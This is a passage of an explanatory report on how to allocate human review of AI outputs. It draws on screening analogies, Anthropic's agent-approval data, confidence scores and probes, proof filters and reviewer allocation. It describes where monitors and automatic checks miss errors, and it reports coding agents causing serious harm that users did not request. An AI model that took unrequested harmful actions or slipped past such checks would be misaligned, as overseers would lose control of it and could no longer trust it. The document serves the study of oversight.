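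Later outcomes are the other source of evidence, as interval cancers are in screening. Anthropic examined coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This favours the automatic check, but users chose their own mode and another AI model graded the harm. The percentages also depend on what the safety system flags. If it flagged trivial problems more often in automatic sessions, the share with serious harm would fall even if those sessions were no safer.

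### How the task differs from screening

A radiologist reading a screening mammogram looks for one disease, and further tests usually show whether the patient has it. Someone reviewing a message or a command has no single kind of error to look for. The reply that overlooked a blood clot may have contained no false sentence. If so, a doctor had to work out what the reply should have said to find the error. An agent's command can also be correct code but do something the user did not want.

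This makes checking slow relative to the work itself. Reading a mammogram takes far less time than assessing a recalled woman, but a Dutch clinician using a draft took 53 seconds before starting a reply, about a third of the time it took to answer without one. To check the draft thoroughly, a clinician has to read the patient's question, look at the record and decide on an answer, which is most of the work of replying.

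A mistaken approval can also be harder to undo. Further tests can correct a mistaken recall, but a database may be gone as soon as the user approves its deletion. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic used its own model to classify nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built, and judged 0.8% irreversible. If people were asked to approve only those, they would see 80 requests per 10,000 actions, and a larger share of the requests would probably be dangerous. But the system would have to recognise which actions are irreversible, and people would never see any it missed.

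### The case for approving everything

Universal approval makes a specific person responsible for every output. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the study by Seegmiller and colleagues, does not expect portals ever to answer patients without a clinician editing the reply first (Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026)). Patients have good reason to want this, because the clinician knows them and is someone they can ask to explain the advice. But if most doctors miss an error, holding one of them accountable afterwards does little to protect the next patient.

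Even poor review prevents some harm. If 100 of 10,000 drafts contained a dangerous error and doctors caught a third of those errors, as in the simulation, review would spare about 33 patients bad advice. This is a strong argument for review where no other check exists, as with most drafted messages. It is weaker for coding agents, because the testers added little to the automatic check.

People may also have information that the automatic check lacks. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. The user could have corrected that error by reading the request. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and describes the automatic check as arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviews every action carefully.

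Anthropic argues that regulators should not require human approval of every action, because this would slow work without necessarily making it safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its experiment and the patient-message simulation both support its doubt that approving every action improves safety. A stronger reason to keep some human approvals is that they generate evidence. Some of the 52 real cases Anthropic used to test its automatic check exist only because an employee read a request and refused it. If people stop reading requests altogether, developers will have to find such cases in other ways, such as randomly auditing actions the check allowed.

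## Choosing which language-model answers to check

An organisation that stops having people approve every output has to choose which ones people will check. Mammography software gives each examination a risk score for this purpose. A language model's answer is only text, so someone has to construct a risk score first.

### Where the risk score comes from

The wording of a language model's answer is a poor guide to whether it is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedging had an AUROC of 0.56 (guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. When a question lacked a necessary detail, only 27 of 471 answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption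 about it.

Asking a model how sure it is works better with some models than with others. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions. Two stated their confidence more accurately than a human tester did, but several did worse than a simple baseline, and the model with the most correct answers was not the best at estimating its own accuracy. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of solving open mathematical conjectures before it attempted 87 of them. The estimates had an AUROC of 0.714, which is fairly good given that the model had picked only problems it thought it had at least a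 50% chance of solving.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that with a fixed review budget, only the order of the confidence scores matters. A model whose stated confidence is 99% for its right answers and 95% for its wrong ones is overconfident, but its scores rank every wrong answer below every right one. If the stated confidence is 99% for every answer, the scores can't help a reviewer choose which ones to check.

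The other common scores don't rely on what the model writes about its own certainty.

| Risk score | How to get it | Extra computing per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | Record how probable the model rated each word it chose | None |
| True/false check | Show the model its own answer and ask whether it is correct | One more pass through the text |
| Agreement | Ask the same question several times and compare the answers | A full new answer for each repeat |
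| Second model's verdict | Ask another model to judge the answer | At least one judgement |
| Probe | Run a small classifier on the model's internal activity | Almost none |

Agreement among repeated answers is easy to count when the answers are numbers. For answers in sentences, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they vary.

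A probe computes a score from a language model's internal numbers. The model produces thousands of these numbers for each word it processes, and the probe multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results. Its developers choose the weights using past answers that they know to be right or wrong. They also need access to the internal numbers, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have.

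### Confidently wrong answers

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, July 2026) compared several of these scores on about 6,100 questions about American companies' financial filings. Each question had a numerical answer, so a program could grade the responses. Wang called an answer confident if eight further attempts all gave the same result. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong.

The three models were small and not new. Google released Gemma-2-9B in June 2024, Meta released Llama-3.1-8B a month later, and Alibaba released Qwen3-8B in April 2025. Wang also switched off Qwen's reasoning mode. Today's leading models would get many more of the questions right, so the error rates below do not apply to them.

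The table shows which errors would reach a reviewer who had time for 20% of the answers.

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, as a share of all answers | 30% | 40% | 32% |
| Confidently wrong answers, as a share of all answers | 19% | 5% | 14% |
| **Share of all errors reached** | | | |
| True/false check | 37% | 36% | 32% |
| Word probabilities and true/false check combined | 38% | 38% | 38% |
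| Probe | 45% | 38% | 44% |
| **Share of confident errors reached** | | | |
| True/false check | 23% | 7% | 22% |
| Word probabilities and true/false check combined | 25% | 11% | 22% |
| Probe read before the model answers | 38% | 30% | 34% |
| Probe read during the answer | 40% | 26% | 33% |

Methods that used only the model's output selected 7% to 25% of the confident errors for review, and probes selected 26% to 40%. A random fifth of the answers would have included 20% of them. For Llama, the output-based methods did worse than chance on these errors because they selected answers that looked doubtful. They still selected nearly twice as many errors overall as a random choice would have.

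Confidently wrong answers correspond to cancers in low-scoring scans, but they make up a much larger share of all errors than those cancers do of all cancers. In Córdoba, the cancers that standard readers found were about 30 times as common in the examinations the AI sent to readers as in those it ruled out. In Wang's study, errors were only about three times as common among unsure answers as among confident ones. Qwen's confident answers contained over 60% of its errors. Skipping an answer because the model always repeats it would therefore be much riskier than skipping a low-scoring mammogram.

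Spending more computing time on these answers would not fix them either. An organisation can have the model answer a doubtful question several more times and take the majority answer, but this would not correct a confident error, because the model has already given the same wrong answer eight times.

One reason for such errors is that tests usually give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this rewards models for guessing. Models can also make errors when they have the relevant knowledge. *HACK* (2025) describes models that answer one version of a question correctly but are highly certain of a wrong answer to another version. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), GPT-5.2, a newer model, still gave wrong answers to 6% of questions comparing two items when it had correctly answered a separate question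 about each item. Confidence was usually lower for wrong answers than for right ones, but it was often still high.

On a second set of financial questions, where only 4% to 7% of answers were confidently wrong, the results were too uncertain to show that the probe did better than the output-based scores. A probe trained on one set and used on the other usually did worse than those scores, so each new task needs its own collection of graded answers. An organisation with an accurate model would have few errors to train the probe on, which is also a problem with deferral rules. Part of what a probe detects may also have little to do with what the model learned in training. When Wang trained a probe on a copy of Qwen with random internal settings, it still reached an AUROC of 0.625 from surface features of the text. The real probes scored between 0.70 and 0.77 on confident answers to the main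 set.

### Ranking errors by whether review can fix them

All of these scores estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that this is not enough to decide what to review. Their formula, published in September 2026, is close to the review value used throughout this report:

*priority = risk of error × ease of repair × severity ÷ review cost*

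They tested it on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims. Half were correct, and the other half contained errors that the researchers had inserted. With time to review 144 answers, or 20%, ranking by risk alone left 60.5% of the errors unreviewed and ranking by the full formula left 60.0%. These results could hardly have differed, because nearly all the answers that each method selected were wrong, and even a perfect ranking would have left 60% of the 360 errors unreviewed.

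The two methods chose different wrong answers, however. Under the benchmark's rules for what can be repaired, ranking by risk led to about 43 repairs and left 88.1% of the errors in place, while the full formula led to about 102 repairs and left 71.6%.

That gain depends on values the researchers assumed. They set the ease of repair for each type of error by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1, one for whether the evidence shows what needs correcting and one for whether there is a single clear correction. When they added 0.2 to both numbers, the advantage disappeared and 88.8% of errors remained. The reason can be seen in the last column of the table, which is calculated from the formula with each number capped at 1.

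| Type of error | Ease of repair | Severity | Ease × severity | Repairable in the benchmark | Ease × severity after adding 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 60 of 60 | 1.00 |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 60 of 60 | 1.00 |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 | 32 of 60 | 1.44 |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 0 of 120 | 1.26 |
| Overstated scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 0 of 60 | 0.50 |

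Answers with wrong numbers can't rise above the cap, so answers with unsupported additions or wrong conclusions move ahead of them. The benchmark never counts a wrong conclusion as repairable, so reviewing an answer with a wrong conclusion receives no credit.

A more basic difficulty is that the benchmark gives no credit for withholding an answer the reviewer can't repair. If it did, the two methods would be nearly tied on the number of errors, and ranking by risk would do better on serious ones. Weighted by severity, 54.9% of the errors went unreviewed under the risk ranking and 66.8% under the full formula, which gave low priority to serious errors that were hard to repair. The formula therefore suits an organisation that has to answer every question better than one that can decline.

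Park and colleagues used no human reviewers, so they did not measure how often people repair each type of error. They also assigned every review the same cost in the main test. The study shows that ease of repair can matter as much as risk, but a manager would have to measure ease of repair before using the formula.

### Filtering out bad proofs before experts read them

In some uses of AI, the rare item worth finding is a good answer. When a model produces hundreds of attempted proofs of an open problem, most are wrong, and a mathematician wants to read as few of those as possible without missing a valid one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) presents a policy that rejects as many invalid proofs as possible while keeping the share of valid ones it rejects under a cap, such as 5%. This is equivalent to rule-out in cancer screening,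 where the cap would limit the share of cancers that go unread.

The number of proofs an expert has to read for each valid one is

*1 + (invalid proofs × share of them kept) ÷ (valid proofs × share of them kept)*

The usual filter collects many verdicts from a model on the whole proof and rejects the proof if enough are negative. Extra verdicts soon stop helping. On one set of problems, the filter rejected 41.4% of invalid proofs with 16 verdicts and 39.7% with 64. Repeated verdicts from one model tend to miss the same errors.

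Nie and colleagues instead use two steps. The first lists possible errors in the proof, section by section, and the second checks 16 times whether each listed error is real and serious. The table compares the two methods with the false-rejection cap at 5%, using an OpenAI model from August 2025 that the researchers chose because it was relatively weak.

| Set of problems | Valid proofs | Invalid proofs rejected, whole-proof verdicts | Invalid proofs rejected, new method |
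|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam university competition | 50 of 108 | 38.4% | 70.4% |
| Hard2Verify, competition level | 37 of 200 | 69.2% | 84.7% |
| First Proof, research level | 35 of 94 | 35.9% | 58.0% |

On average, the new method left 46% fewer invalid proofs for people to read. If one proof in 100 were valid and the filters performed as they did on the research-level problems, an expert would read about 45 proofs for each valid one, versus 68 with whole-proof verdicts and 100 with no filter.

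The cap is much less certain than the savings. The research-level set had only 35 valid proofs, so a 5% cap allowed the method to reject only one of them. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same proofs they used for the test. In a smaller check with a threshold set on other proofs, the method rejected 45 of 58 invalid proofs and 2 of 50 valid ones. With only 50 valid proofs, the true rate of false rejections could be from under 1% to about 14%.

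Experts helped label the test proofs as valid or invalid, but nobody measured how long they took or how often they were wrong. The researchers also used the method on real mathematics, with stronger models. It found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they checked. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions still held after corrections. The method also helped prove three open conjectures. These results don't show how many false alarms experts had to dismiss.

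### Learning which kinds of task need human labels

Human checking can also measure how people's judgements differ from an AI's predictions. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, April 2026) proposes a policy for a company that uses AI to predict, for example, how customers would answer survey questions. The company collects some real answers to correct the predictions and has to decide how many to collect for each question. The policy minimises the error in the final averages rather than trying to catch individual wrong predictions.

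If the company knew how hard each question was, it would follow a rule from 1934 by the statistician Jerzy Neyman:

*number of human answers ∝ √(importance × difficulty ÷ cost per answer)*

Difficulty here means how much people's answers to a question vary after allowing for the AI's prediction. The number of human answers a question needs grows with the square root of its difficulty, so a question that is ten times as difficult needs only about three times as many. The company doesn't know the difficulties at first, so the policy estimates them from the answers as they arrive. It gives priority to questions that seem difficult or whose difficulty is still uncertain.

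The researchers tested this by replaying a survey of over 2,000 people, with predictions from GPT-4.1-mini on 68 questions. The policy needed up to 4.5% fewer human answers than an even split to reach the same accuracy. Below about 1,650 answers in total, or 24 per question, the even split was more accurate. If the first few people all say yes to a yes-or-no question, the policy classifies it as easy and stops collecting answers too soon. The savings were larger in simulated data, at up to 22.7%. The test used real people's survey answers but did not include human review of AI outputs.

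A saving of 4.5% would rarely justify a complicated system, but the square-root rule could be very useful for random audits. Among the Manchester cervical slides that needed "no further review", lesions were far more common in the non-routine ones. To estimate the overall lesion rate in this group as precisely as possible, an audit using the rule would draw about 48% of its sample from the non-routine slides, though they made up only 18% of the group.

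### Spare reviews for borderline papers

A review can also be wasted on an uncertain answer if resolving the uncertainty wouldn't change any decision. Scientific conferences often have more reviewers than they need to give each paper the minimum number of reviews. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues, February 2026) proposes giving the spare reviews to papers near the line between acceptance and rejection, where one more opinion is most likely to change the outcome. The AI only chooses which papers get an extra review, and people still decide which to accept.

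The researchers tested the idea on 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. GPT-5-mini compared 20,000 pairs of papers, and a statistical model turned the results into a ranking. The researchers then took the 30% of papers around the acceptance line. Of these, 41% were borderline according to the conference's scores and decisions, compared with the 30% that random selection would give.

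At a conference with 30,000 papers and 9,000 spare reviews, using the ranking would put about 990 more spare reviews on borderline papers than assigning them at random. An extra review changes the decision on a borderline paper 2.4 percentage points more often than on other papers, so about 24 more decisions would change. The 95% confidence interval for that difference is 0.3 to 4.5 points, or about 3 to 45 decisions.

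Epstein and colleagues call these improved decisions, but they only estimated how often decisions would change. They took papers with at least four reviews, removed one and used a statistical model to predict whether the outcome would be different. The reviews were real, but no paper received an additional one. Still, the reviews are spare and the ranking would cost only about $3,600, so even a small gain could be worthwhile. The researchers also recommend assigning some of the extra reviews at random, so that a fourth review does not mark a paper as borderline. Those random reviews would also show how much an extra review changes decisions on papers the AI considers clear-cut.

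A reviewer's time can also be divided within a single paper. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, split reviewing into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and asked which of them a person should judge. Their rule favours aspects where people's scores vary in ways the AI's scores do not track and that variation affects the overall score. If the AI always overrates an aspect by the same amount, a fixed correction can replace the human check. On 3,408 ICLR papers, human judgements on three aspects, added to the AI's scores, predicted the average reviewer score almost as well as judgements on all ten. The same three aspects worked for every paper, so a fixed checklist would have been enough. But a language model had extracted the "human" judgements from old reviews. Nobody has tested whether a reviewer who is asked about only three aspects judges them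 as well as one who reviews the whole paper.

### What the medical trials measured

The most important number missing from these studies is how often reviewers catch the errors sent to them. Wang counts an error as caught once the answer is in the pile for review. For Qwen, the probe reached 22% more errors than the true/false check, but more of them were confident errors, which may also be harder for people to notice. In Anthropic's coding study, testers refused dangerous commands only about a third as often when the automatic check had missed them as when it had caught them. If reviewers were a third as good at catching confident errors as unsure ones, the probe's lead would shrink from 22% to about 4%. If they were a quarter as good, it would nearly disappear. In MASAI and CADET II, human readers made the decisions, so the numbers of cancers found already included their mistakes.

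The medical trials also followed people whose examinations had received less attention. MASAI counted interval cancers for two years. The answer keys in the language-model benchmarks identify every error among the unreviewed answers, while a screening programme learns of only some of its errors. But an answer key can't show whether anyone acted on a wrong answer or how much harm it did, and severity has half the influence in a formula like that of Park and colleagues when all reviews require the same resources and risks are similar. In actual use there is no answer key, so errors in unreviewed answers stay hidden, as they do under rule-out.

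MASAI and the Córdoba trial compared AI-supported reading with double reading, which the programmes already used. Two of the language-model studies come close to this, since Ye and colleagues compared their policy with an even split and Epstein and colleagues compared theirs with random assignment. The others mainly compared one automatic score or filter with another. None of the language-model studies compared its policy with how an organisation's own staff currently choose what to check.

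A company could run such a comparison without splitting its customers into groups. As in Córdoba, it could apply its current rule and a new one to the same answers and have reviewers read everything that either rule selects, without telling them which rule selected it. If each rule selected 20% of 1,000 answers, reviewers would read at most 400. The company would also need to audit the answers that neither rule selected. A small random sample would be enough for a model that makes as many mistakes as Qwen did. When the probe chose which of Qwen's answers to review, about one in five of the unread answers was still wrong, so a random 300 of them would contain about 60 errors.
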